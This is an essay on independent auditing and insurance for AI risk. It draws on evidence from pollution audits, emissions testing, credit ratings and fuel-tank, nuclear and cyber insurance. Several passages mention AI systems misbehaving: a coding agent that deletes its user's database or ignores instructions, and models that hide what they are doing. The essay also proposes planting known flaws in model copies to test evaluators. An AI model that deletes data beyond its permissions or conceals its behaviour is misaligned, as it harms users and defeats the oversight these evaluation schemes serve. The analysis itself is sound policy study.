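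Factory audits show a similar pattern. Clothing brands and other buyers require their suppliers to meet standards on safety and working conditions, and private auditors check whether they do. In 2012, a few weeks after auditors certified a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the audit team had less training or experience, or included someone who had audited the supplier before.

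Who paid for each audit was not random in this study. A supplier that offers to pay for its own audit may run a better factory, in which case an accurate audit would find fewer violations. The finding is more convincing alongside the bond ratings and the Gujarat experiment, because that explanation doesn't work for their results.

Investors and buyers are in roughly the position of an AI deployer or its insurer, since they rely on the report and lose money if it is wrong. The records suggest that an evaluator working for a deployer or insurer would be stricter than one working for the developer, but it might still not be neutral. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that raters paid by investors tended to favour the paying investor's position, and that scrutiny from a sophisticated group of other investors reduced the bias. A hospital that has already built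 its records system around a model may not want to hear that the model is unreliable. An insurer might welcome a harsh report because it justifies a higher premium.

### When checkers compete for customers

Drivers in New York State choose and pay the garage that tests their car's emissions, but most of the harm from a dirty exhaust falls on other people. A driver therefore usually wants a pass, whether or not the car deserves one. Garages have good reason to give it. The state fixes the price of the test, so they can't compete on price, and they stand to earn much more from repairs, which for one popular model come to more than $2,200 a year. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

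*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. After controlling for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood, it found that each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised a facility's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars fail, this means a little over one failure in a hundred becomes a pass. The first competitor had about three times the effect of the average one. Recently opened facilities, which had customers to win, responded more strongly than established ones.

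Busy areas might have higher pass rates for reasons other than competition, so Bennett and colleagues looked at facilities that can't lose customers to a rival. Some 442 facilities test only the vehicles of their own organisation, such as a police department or a telephone company. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of facilities nearby.

They also compared older and newer cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the car's computer, but this resets several indicators that take many miles of driving to become ready again. A car from 2000 or earlier can take the test with two indicators not ready, but a car from 2001 or later can have only one, which makes the trick harder on newer cars. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. A test that is harder to fake seems to protect against the pressure to be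 lenient, even when the customer chooses and pays the inspector.

If many AI evaluators competed for the business of developers who want a clean report, there would be more testing capacity, but each evaluator would have more reason to be lenient. Letting deployers choose the evaluator would help only if they wanted accurate results. A bank whose own money is at risk has reason to want them, much as a bond investor does, but a firm whose errors mostly harm strangers has less reason to, like a driver whose car pollutes.

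### Which remedies to copy

The evidence is broadest for no longer letting firms choose and pay their own auditors. This change was part of the package that worked in Gujarat, and the records on who pays also support it. The evidence for random assignment comes only from Gujarat, where the researchers never tested it alone.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their package depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditor, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would keep getting work, even if a central pool paid the fees. If the fee didn't cover the cost of an honest audit, randomly assigned auditors would still skip the measurements. Without back-checks, auditors could pocket the higher pay or pass it back to the plant as a kickback. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit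 was reasonably high.

Good evidence also supports repeating the checker's work, provided it happens often enough and has consequences. In 2010 New York State carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of its testing facilities, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. But the average facility did about 600 tests a year, so one audited once or twice could still be lenient nearly all the time. In Gujarat the colleges repeated one reading in five, and in the second year the auditor's pay depended on the results.

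Rotation, or replacing the auditor after a set period, is weaker on its own. The factory audits suggest that a fresh team notices more. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with a longer relationship with their rating agency had better ratings than similar companies but did not default less often. Investors seemed to know this and demanded a discount on those companies' bonds. But Gujarat already barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and 29% of readings were still falsely reported as compliant. If the plant also picks the next auditor, rotation may only replace one lenient auditor with another.

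### What carries over to AI

The back-checks in Gujarat worked because a second inspector can repeat a pollution measurement. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same outlets by the same method, typically ten days after the auditor. If the auditor had reported half as much dust as the college found, either the plant's emissions had changed in the meantime or the auditor was wrong. A change in emissions becomes a less plausible explanation when the same gap appears at many plants.

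Some AI failures are common enough to check in this way. Suppose a coding agent ignores an instruction in one session out of 20. An honest test of 1,000 sessions would find about 50 failures and almost never fewer than 30, so an evaluator who reported ten would need to explain the low count. The comparison is useless for the much rarer deletion fault in the first section, because an honest evaluator would probably see no deletions in 1,000 sessions and would report the same result as one who never ran the test. If a second evaluator then saw a deletion, that would be little evidence of whether the first had run the test. Both evaluators would also have to test the same version of the model, with the same filters and tools, and developers change these often.

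Many other failures have no agreed measure. Gujarat limits dust to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but there is no such number for reckless business advice or for how far a model hides what it is doing. An accuracy bonus needs a true value to compare evaluators' reports against. Without one, a scheme could pay evaluators for agreeing with each other, but they could all agree by running the same familiar benchmark and missing the same things.

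A pass mark creates a problem because it gives checkers and the firms they check a target. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Researchers detected this manipulation, and the false dust readings in Gujarat, by looking for suspicious gaps and clusters around the limit in large sets of results. Developers release too few frontier models for a regulator to find such patterns in a list of passes and fails.

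Duflo and colleagues mention a contract, proposed in older economic theory, in which whoever hires the inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. They consider back-checks a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution varies on its own, but the contract may suit AI better than repeating readings. A government evaluator could train a known flaw into some copies of a model, mix them with clean copies and ask a private evaluator to tell them apart. This would measure the private evaluator's skill and honesty without anyone needing to know the real model's true failure rate. The auditing game with a hidden objective, described in the first section, worked similarly. However, a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one, and planting it in a closed model requires the developer's help.

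The shortage of evaluators is harder to fix. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted to join the reformed system than it had plants for. OpenAI's programme has four outside assessors. Choosing among the four at random still stops the developer from picking its own assessor, but each assessor can expect to work for the same few developers repeatedly and has reason to stay on good terms with them. The experts who could repeat an assessor's work to check it are mostly at the other three firms, which compete for the same contracts. Gujarat avoided this conflict by using colleges that never audited the plants in question. Government evaluators could do these repeat checks for AI, since they don't sell their services to developers. This might be a better use of a small public staff than trying to do the first test of every model.

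Short assignments would also waste what auditors learn about a developer. Apollo Research's team spent four months inside OpenAI, and a yearly draw would replace it with a new team that had to start again. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about a client is expensive, as it is in financial auditing. For AI that probably means several years with one developer, with back-checks to keep auditors from getting too close to it. Proposals for licensed AI verifiers would have to settle who assigns verifiers to developers and who funds the work.

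Access limits all of these schemes. The Gujarat regulator could get the colleges into factories without warning. A second evaluator can likewise test a released AI product without the developer's knowledge by opening an ordinary account, much as New York sends undercover cars to its garages. But an ordinary account gives the evaluator only query access, and no access to models that the company uses only internally.

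Accurate reports also have little effect unless somebody is willing to act on them. In the year before the audit experiment, the Gujarat regulator cut off water or power to about one plant in ten. It used its most severe measures, warnings of closure and disconnection, in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The very dirty plants reduced their pollution once their auditors began reporting accurately, while the others polluted about as much as before.

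## Whether insurers have reduced accidents in other industries

An insurer saves money when an insured client avoids an accident, so it has a reason to look for faults. Auditors who depend on their clients' goodwill often lack that incentive. But insurance also gives clients less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. It therefore makes an industry safer only if the insurer's efforts prevent more accidents than the clients' reduced care causes. Economists have measured the net effect for a few kinds of insurance, with mixed results.

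### The claim that insurers act as regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers already do much of a safety regulator's work and sometimes do it better. An insurer can charge careful clients less, inspect clients' premises, require certain safeguards as a condition of coverage, or refuse coverage. Pollution insurers, for example, send engineers to inspect how their clients dispose of waste. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that some of these insurers give discounts of up to 30% to firms that join private schemes with stricter rules and on-site audits. Insurers also jointly fund research, including a facility that simulates hurricanes to compare ways of building houses.

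A condensed version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains why an insurer might do this better than a government agency. An agency usually has to decide whether everyone must install sprinklers, whereas an insurer can offer a discount for sprinklers and let each owner decide whether they are worth the cost. Unlike an agency, an insurer also loses money when it misjudges the risk.

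Insurers as a group could profit from a dangerous world, because people buy more insurance when they have more to fear. In *The Dark Side of Insurance*, Avraham and Porat (2023) give the example of cyberattacks, where the ransoms insurers pay fund further attacks, which bring the insurers more customers. But an insurer that has collected its premiums gains by preventing a loss. US car insurers, for example, lobbied to make airbags compulsory.

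Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz call the idea that insurers act as regulators the "regulation thesis", and they argued in 2022 that its supporters expect too much of it. They think most of what insurers do only makes up for the carelessness that insurance itself causes. A deductible, for example, makes clients more careful because they pay the first part of each loss themselves, but Abraham and Schwarcz see that part as risk the insurer has left uninsured. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, discusses their critique at length.

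If they are right, the evidence has to show that clients have fewer accidents than they would have had with no insurance at all. Few studies make that comparison, and it isn't enough to show that some insurers manage their clients better than others.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The best evidence that insurers reduce accidents comes from petrol stations. In 1988 US federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks to show they could pay for cleaning up a leak. An owner could buy private insurance or join a state fund that offered similar cover. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana soon set up such funds. Owners who joined typically paid about $100 per tank per year, however old or rusty the tank was, and a tax on fuel covered most of the funds' costs.

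By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance.

Private insurers charged according to the risk of a leak. In 2004 one large insurer's basic premium ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost at most about $3,000 more than a single-walled one and saved the owner more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value. The same insurer charged 10% to 20% more after a leak. In 1997 one of three insurers refused to cover an unprotected steel system from 1975.

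*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks. After Michigan switched, the share of its tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to the neighbouring states. Yin and colleagues estimate that this prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, saving about $400m at an average clean-up cost of $125,000. Owners avoided these leaks by closing or replacing leak-prone tanks before they failed.

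The design rules out a common problem in insurance data, that risky firms may choose different cover from careful ones, because the state funds were so cheap that almost every owner used them where they existed. Under-reporting is harder to rule out, because privately insured owners pay more after reporting a leak. Yin and colleagues have no data on hidden leaks but think owners had little to gain from hiding them, since the fine was $11,000 a day and anyone who later bought the site would normally test the soil. Michigan was the only state that switched, so another change there at the same time could explain part of the fall.

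The study doesn't settle the argument with Abraham and Schwarcz. The state funds were also a form of insurance, and a bad one for safety because careful and careless owners paid the same. The Michigan result therefore shows that insurance priced by risk leads to fewer leaks than insurance at a flat fee, but not that insured stations leak less than stations that pay for their own leaks. Small stations may not be able to pay for their own leaks, since many couldn't cover the damages from a serious one. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, find that fines give such firms too little reason to be careful.

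The funds also had trouble enforcing their own conditions. They were supposed to cover only owners who met federal technical standards, but an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that states did not necessarily use their power to withhold payment. Refusing to pay might leave a site polluted, which the fund existed to clean up. Any public body that both compensates victims and polices those who cause harm could face the same problem.

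Tanks are also unusually easy to insure well. Most serious leaks come from slow corrosion, and an insurer can judge much of the risk from the tank's age and material. The repair is well understood, and several manufacturers sell it. An insurer that wanted to charge less for a safer AI model would have no comparable feature to look for, although it could check whether a client keeps its backups separate from its live data.

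### Drivers with and without supervision

The evidence from car insurance is mixed. Jin and Vasserman studied a US programme in which drivers let their insurer monitor their driving for a possible discount. According to Trout, safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and those who did then became 30% safer.

That is a large effect for people who were already careful. But every driver in the comparison had insurance, so the result shows the value of monitoring rather than insurance itself. The effect on drivers who declined monitoring could be larger or smaller. A deployer with a badly configured AI agent might also decline monitoring by its insurer.

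Cohen and Dehejia (2004) come closer to the relevant comparison because they studied how compulsory insurance laws affected traffic deaths. Trout cites their study as strong evidence of moral hazard. The two results are compatible, since insurance can make drivers careless and monitoring can then make some of them careful again. But the effects can't be added together because they come from different drivers and different measures of safety.

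Studies of pollution insurance suggest that its effect on safety depends on the size of the risk. Trout finds that cover for frequent, minor pollution has at best made firms slightly safer and has sometimes made them more careless. Cover for catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaking waste tanks, seems to have reduced accidents. The fuel-tank study is part of the evidence on catastrophic pollution, so it isn't independent support for the pattern.

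### Inspectors for reactors and crash tests for cars

American Nuclear Insurers is a pool of insurance companies that covers US nuclear plants for harm to the public. When the industry began, utilities largely refused to build reactors because they couldn't get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 clarified who would be liable for an accident, required plants to carry insurance and promised government help with losses above the insured amount. In response, insurers formed the pool.

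The pool's nuclear engineers regularly inspect the plants and give each one an Engineering Rating Factor. A poor rating adds a surcharge to the plant's premium. The ratings correlate with reports by the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission and with a safety index kept by the industry's oversight body. This suggests that the ratings reflect real differences in safety, although some of the agreement could come from inspectors reading each other's reports.

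Trout also argues that nuclear insurers estimated the risk better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. The latest government report at the time had estimated once in 20,000 years, and accident records later showed that the insurers were closer. But premiums also include a margin for expenses, profit and uncertainty, so the study's figure depends on how much of the premium it counted as expected loss. If insurers charge more because they are uncertain, that extra charge can be mistaken for an accurate forecast.

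In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) credits insurers with part of a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at US nuclear plants. But government and industry inspectors were visiting the same plants, and there were no uninsured reactors for comparison. The insurers also cap their losses, and the cap has barely risen since 1957 after adjusting for inflation.

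The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund entirely, evaluates products instead of policyholders. It tests how well new cars protect people in a crash and publishes the ratings. According to the Cato Institute's article, insurers have published such ratings for over 50 years, and their ratings are often stricter than the government's. Buyers use the insurers' ratings to choose cars, which gives manufacturers a reason to improve their designs.

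Manufacturers neither choose nor pay the Institute, so it avoids the conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits. Joint funding by insurers also solves a free-rider problem, because an insurer that ran crash tests alone would pay the whole cost while its rivals' customers also got safer cars. Trout says that insurers' ratings and their campaign for airbags contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century. He doesn't estimate how much they contributed, and better roads and medicine must have contributed as well.

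AI insurers could copy the Institute by jointly funding tests. At least for models on sale, they could run these tests through ordinary accounts without the developer's permission. They would only be able to query the models, but that could still reveal failures, just as crash testers can find out that a roof collapses without seeing the manufacturer's internal documents.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking and computer failures. It is the closest precedent for AI because the technology changes quickly, the risk depends heavily on the client's set-up, and one faulty product can hurt thousands of firms at once. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that cyber insurers have largely failed to make their clients safer. Schwarcz also co-wrote the 2022 critique, so the two papers aren't independent.

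Their account begins with the application form, a long questionnaire that insurers have usually used to judge a client's security. A firm may report that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but the answer often doesn't show how the firm has set it up. A company that protects its email but not the account that controls its backups could truthfully tick "yes". Because insurers haven't been able to tell good security from bad, they have set most premiums by a firm's revenue or industry. A firm that spends more on security therefore often gets no discount, unlike Michigan's tank owners.

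Insurers could inspect more thoroughly, but they fear losing business. Brokers and clients prefer a quick application, and a client who dislikes one insurer's questions can go to another. Similarly, New York's garages gave more lenient tests when they faced more competition. Unlike a garage, however, a lenient insurer pays for some of the resulting losses, so it has a reason to be stricter.

Insurers also had little data to learn from. For a long time, US companies had to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, which they usually kept quiet. Early policies mainly covered data breaches because insurers knew something about those losses. Insurers later extended their cover and collected their own claims records, but criminals changed tactics and the old records became a poor guide. Schwarcz and Wolff describe a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 that surprised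 insurers and led them to double or triple many premiums.

The most damaging criticism of cyber insurers is that they can lose much of what they could have learned from a breach. They often supply a lawyer to oversee the investigation, and the lawyer may not want anyone to record which safeguards were missing, because a customer suing the firm could use that record in court. As a result, even an insurer with thousands of claims may not know whether the firms that suffered breaches lacked a particular safeguard.

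Trout accepts much of this history but thinks insurers have begun to learn. He writes that they now scan clients' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying only on an annual form. Specialist technology firms made this possible, as did partnerships with cloud providers, which already have much of the information an insurer needs. Insurers have also agreed to require some safeguards from every client, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual computers for signs of an attack.

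Independent scans deal directly with the weakness of questionnaires, but it isn't clear how common or effective they are. Three months before Trout's article, Schwarcz and Wolff wrote that many insurers still relied on questionnaires, and none of the three says what share of policies involves a scan. Trout's longer paper also cites Talesh and Cunningham (2021), who found that new data and technology had changed insurers' behaviour very little. Their study may be too early to capture the change.

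The stronger evidence in Trout's 2025 paper is about prices. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3bn of insured losses, yet cyber insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay out in claims, was only 32.4% that year. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed computers around the world, doesn't seem to have raised premiums much. Trout concludes that insurers price cyber risk fairly well overall.

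His own benchmark makes this less impressive. He gives 40% to 60% as the usual target and says that a ratio below 40% suggests overcharging, so 32.4% shows that insurers protected themselves without showing that they knew the risk precisely. He acknowledges that they did so partly by excluding catastrophes or setting low limits on them. A profitable insurer's clients may also suffer as many breaches as other firms. Neither side of this debate compares breaches at insured firms with breaches at similar uninsured firms, which would decide it.

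Results were good except in 2020 and 2021, when loss ratios rose sharply. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers. That probably explains some of the losses, but insurers had also misjudged the ransomware criminals. If ransomware claims were already surging in 2019, as Schwarcz and Wolff say, the pandemic can't explain all the losses.

Even premiums based only on a firm's size and industry might do some good. The firm still pays more as it expands into risky work, so it may expand more slowly. Such premiums would discourage an AI company from deploying a system too widely, but they would not reward it for testing the system better.

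### When a lawyer is cheaper than a repair

Liability insurance covers the damages a client owes to others, so an insurer's losses can fall even when the harm does not. For example, a client that destroys evidence of its own negligence reduces its liability without making anyone safer.

An invented example shows how this could affect an AI insurer. Suppose a client's coding agent is likely to cost the insurer $1m a year in damages. Hiring lawyers to control what the client writes down would cost $100,000 and cut the damages by 40%, a net saving of $300,000. Restricting the agent's permissions would cost $350,000 and halve the number of accidents, a net saving of $150,000. The insurer therefore hires the lawyers, which reduces the damages to $600,000. The restrictions would then save only $300,000, less than they cost.

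Under strict liability, evidence of carelessness would matter much less, and the lawyers might cut damages by only 5%, or $50,000, which is less than their fee. The insurer would then pay for the restrictions. Trout therefore thinks regulation by insurance works better under strict liability than under negligence.

One example is US workers' compensation, which made employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. Once the law was clear, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Many other things changed in those years, including the machinery, so we can't attribute the whole decline to insurers. But Ben-Shahar and Logue cite direct evidence that workplaces, especially at larger firms, became safer when premiums depended on past injuries.

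A second drawback of negligence is that courts often judge a firm against normal practice in its industry. This gives an insurer good reason to bring its worst clients up to that standard but less reason to pay for research that would raise it, because a higher standard would expose its other clients to new claims. An insurer that gives serious safety advice can also be sued if the advice is bad, which discourages some from offering it.

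Schwarcz and Wolff think this problem weakens the whole case for using liability to make AI safer. They prefer laws that require companies to report incidents and safeguards. Trout, though more optimistic about insurers, agrees that such laws would help. He says rules on disclosing data breaches made it harder for firms to hide breaches and poor security, so insurers and clients put more effort into preventing harm. Both sides think insurers need regulators to supply this information.

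### The conditions for success

Trout reviews cases like these to work out when insurers reduce harm. He thinks they try hardest when they have a lot of money at stake on one client. Visiting a small shop may cost more than it saves, while people in the industry told him that policies with limits above about $100m get far more attention than the rest. Insurers tend to sell limited cover for small new risks and use the claims to work out what to charge. They can't do this with catastrophic risks, because the first claim could ruin them, so they either study the risk in advance or refuse to cover it.

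Even sceptics accept that specialist insurers do better than general insurers at reducing accidents. Trout notes that nearly all the best-known successes involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders. Members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents, so they have a reason to watch each other and share what they learn. He thinks the worst arrangement is a public compensation fund with a flat charge, like the one that failed in Michigan.

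He also favours markets with few insurers. If one company pays to make a client safer, a rival can offer that client a lower premium and take the benefit. An insurer with a monopoly keeps the benefit, and a study of Swiss home insurance found that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. Ben-Shahar and Logue say almost the opposite, that competition pushes insurers to find cheap ways of reducing risk so they can lower their prices. Both could be true of different risks. In a competitive market, an insurer should gain business by checking for a double-walled tank, which takes one line on a form, but lose it by annoying clients with a two-week inspection.

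Finally, insurers have to know that a risk exists. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through Covid-19 fairly well. Business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns, and some wrongly believed that their contracts excluded pandemics. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. They paid out $32.5bn after the attacks, and many then stopped covering terrorism or raised their prices enormously. Trout recommends exercises that look for unfamiliar threats, because insurers can begin to price even a very uncertain risk once someone has identified it.

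Insurers are also poorly placed to reduce risks that take decades to appear. Asbestos insurers faced claims long after workers had breathed in the dust, when higher premiums could no longer prevent the exposure. An AI system that gave subtly bad medical advice for years could cause the same problem.

| | Fuel tanks | Nuclear plants | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policyholders | Many, often small | Few and large | Many, of all sizes |
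| Insurers | Several, in competition | One specialist pool for public liability | Many, in competition |
| What insurers check | Age, material and past leaks | The plant itself, through engineers | Questionnaires and, more recently, scans |
| How fast the risk changes | Slowly | Slowly | Quickly, as attackers adapt |
| What happened to accidents | Leaks fell over 20% against neighbouring states | Incidents fell more than tenfold, with no comparison group | Disputed |

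The case with the best evidence doesn't fit Trout's conditions very well. Michigan's insurers competed and sold modest policies to small businesses, yet tank leaks fell. Owners had to buy insurance, insurers could easily recognise a dangerous tank, and the danger didn't change from year to year. Large policies and specialist insurers probably matter most when the risk is hard to see and someone must pay an expert to look for it.

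Both situations occur in AI. An insurer covering thousands of deployers could use a short list of visible safeguards, such as separate backups and a confirmation step before deletion, much as Michigan's insurers used the age of a tank. Finding a dangerous tendency in the model itself is closer to inspecting a reactor. Frontier developers are few enough for that approach, but the insurer would need AI specialists in place of nuclear engineers, and Trout concedes that almost everyone with that expertise works in the AI industry.

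## What insurers cover, exclude and test in AI

Most of the AI risk that insurers carry is in policies that don't mention AI, which the industry calls silent cover. General liability insurance covers a business for accidental harm to other people, and professional liability insurance covers mistakes in its services. If an AI transcription tool records the wrong dose and a clinic harms a patient, that is an ordinary healthcare claim, as a National Law Review article on AI agents in healthcare explains, and the clinic's insurer should pay unless an exclusion applies. Aon, a large insurance broker, puts more than 90% of insured AI risk under silent cover, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Hindustan Times.

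Under silent cover, an insurer may have to pay for AI errors that it has neither priced nor looked for. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, insurers can't see which models their clients run, what they use them for, or whether the safeguards they claim to have exist. Clients can't be sure of payment either, because cyber policies mostly cover break-ins and data leaks and might not pay when an agent with valid credentials deletes its own user's database. A firm in PocketOS's position could find that none of its policies covers the loss, even though none excludes AI.

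### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording that most US commercial insurers use. In July 2025 it published three versions of an optional generative AI exclusion that insurers can attach to general liability policies. These took effect in January 2026. The examples in the table are invented.

| Form | What it removes | A claim it could remove |
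|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A shop's chatbot gives bad wiring advice and a customer's house burns down |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only, which includes defamation | The chatbot falsely accuses a rival shop of fraud |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and finished work | A wall designed with AI collapses after the builder has left |

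All three exclusions define generative AI as any trained, machine-based system with "the ability to create content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents. This definition covers every frontier AI system.

CG 40 47 excludes a claim if it arises out of generative AI. A builder who used AI for one cost estimate on an otherwise conventional job could lose cover for a later claim if the estimate contributed to it. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that if an AI-assisted drawing leads to a structural failure, the insurer may refuse to pay even if staff had checked and approved the drawing. If insurers do refuse such claims, reviewing AI output would not protect a client's cover.

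Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. Berkley's "absolute" version excludes any claim arising from the actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". Read literally, it could leave a firm without cover because a supplier used AI. Hamilton Select's exclusion for professional liability applies only to generative AI used by the client. Very broad wording is risky for the insurer because courts interpret ambiguous terms against whoever wrote them, and a policyholder could argue that a definition that might include predictive text is ambiguous.

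Insurers exclude AI partly because the alternatives look worse to them. Another National Law Review article describes those alternatives as covering AI losses that insurers never charged for or turning away every business that uses AI. An exclusion lets insurers keep these clients without covering their AI losses.

### Counting the exclusions

Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* says insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. The figure comes from Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance, and originally meant something slightly different. According to Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Trades Coverage found 4,078 filing records up to 31 July in 49 states and the District of Columbia, of which 2,369 were already in force. The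 filings also covered more than general liability, including umbrella policies (which pay once another policy reaches its limit) and errors-and-omissions policies (which cover professional mistakes).

Trades Coverage counts filing records, not policies, and counts them state by state, so one insurer that files the same form nationwide can account for dozens of records. Insuraviews, a firm that analyses insurance filings, found that seven insurers made more than 60% of the generative-AI filings in its sample from early 2026. Trades Coverage's count also leaves out insurers that don't have to file their wording with the states, so it could understate the spread of exclusions in that part of the market.

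State regulators have rarely objected. CSIS cites a report by The Information that regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests by April 2026. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that Insuraviews found just over 41% of filings approved and fewer than 1% rejected. The two samples differ, and many of Insuraviews' filings were probably still awaiting a decision.

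Insurers may not use the exclusions they have filed. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that if they exclude AI, it will advise clients to look for cover elsewhere. Marsh makes money by finding cover for those clients, so it has its own reason to object. The filings show that insurers want the option to exclude AI risk, but they don't show how many businesses have lost cover.

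### What an exclusion does to the incentive to check

In the economic model described earlier, a party's effort depends on the share of the harm it bears. An insurer that excludes AI losses bears none, so it gains nothing by finding out why a coding agent deletes databases or by making clients restrict their agents.

An insurer that excludes AI-related losses still has a reason to investigate an accident, because it doesn't have to pay if it can show that AI contributed. The client has the opposite interest and may be reluctant to record that an AI system drew a faulty plan. Both sides would then spend money arguing over whether AI was involved, and neither would need to learn what went wrong inside the system.

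When a policy excludes AI losses, the client bears them itself, so it has as much reason to check the system as it would without insurance. This is true only if the client knows about the exclusion and can afford the loss. A small contractor may not notice an exclusion added at renewal, and one with few assets would go bankrupt and leave the injured person unpaid.

Insurers might also exclude AI now and study it so they can sell separate cover later, as they did with cyber risk. So far they have sold little separate AI cover.

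### The cover that companies can buy

Joerg Proeve, a consultant to insurers, surveys sellers of dedicated AI liability cover in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. He calls the total premium for this cover "immaterial". The products have little in common, and many of the sellers don't test AI systems.

| Seller | What it offers | How it judges the risk |
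|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Payment if a model falls below an agreed accuracy or gives discriminatory results | Evaluates the model's performance |
| Armilla | Separate AI liability cover | Draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Cover for AI systems that it has certified | Runs thousands of simulated attacks and misuses |
| Testudo | AI liability cover | Analyses past AI lawsuits |
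| Cowbell | Cyber insurance | Includes some AI factors in its cyber risk rating |
| Vouch, Hartford, Hiscox | Technology errors-and-omissions cover with an AI clause added | Looks at revenue, headcount, line of business and past claims |

The reinsurer Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, has sold AI cover since 2018. A spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that its limits go up to $50m. CSIS puts the most a client can get from the specialist products at $25m to $50m. Armilla, AIUC and Testudo sell through Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where insurers let firms like these write policies on their behalf.

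Even dedicated AI policies can have large gaps. Bloomberg Law reports that some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. If a developer replaces the model behind a product, the deployer may have to tell its insurer or lose cover. Such a policy at least gives the insurer a reason to ask what changed. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the client can't explain, which could rule out any frontier model, since even developers can't fully explain what their models do.

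### How much of the underwriting is testing

An underwriter, who decides whether to insure a client and at what price, can question the client or test the system. The Wall Street Journal reports that insurers often base policies for AI risks on simulation tests, which estimate how likely the system is to make errors. AIUC runs such tests under its own standard, AIUC-1, and sells insurance after certifying the system. Its first publicly named customer was ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices.

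Thousands of simulations can find common faults but may miss rare ones. If an agent deletes protected data once in 10,000 sessions, 5,000 ordinary test sessions would have a 39% chance of catching the fault. Adversarial tests should do better because they create the conditions in which systems fail, though how much better depends on whether the tester has thought of the right conditions.

Proeve objects that the results aren't independent when the same company tests the system and sells the insurance. That is a problem for other insurers that might want to rely on them. Having to pay claims ought to give the company a reason to test honestly that a private auditor hired by a developer doesn't have. But Beazley, a Lloyd's insurer, issues AIUC's policies and owes the claims. AIUC's incentive to be strict therefore depends partly on how much it loses when a certified system fails. If it earned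 fees for certificates and lost little on claims, its incentives would be closer to those of a New York garage that tests its customers' cars.

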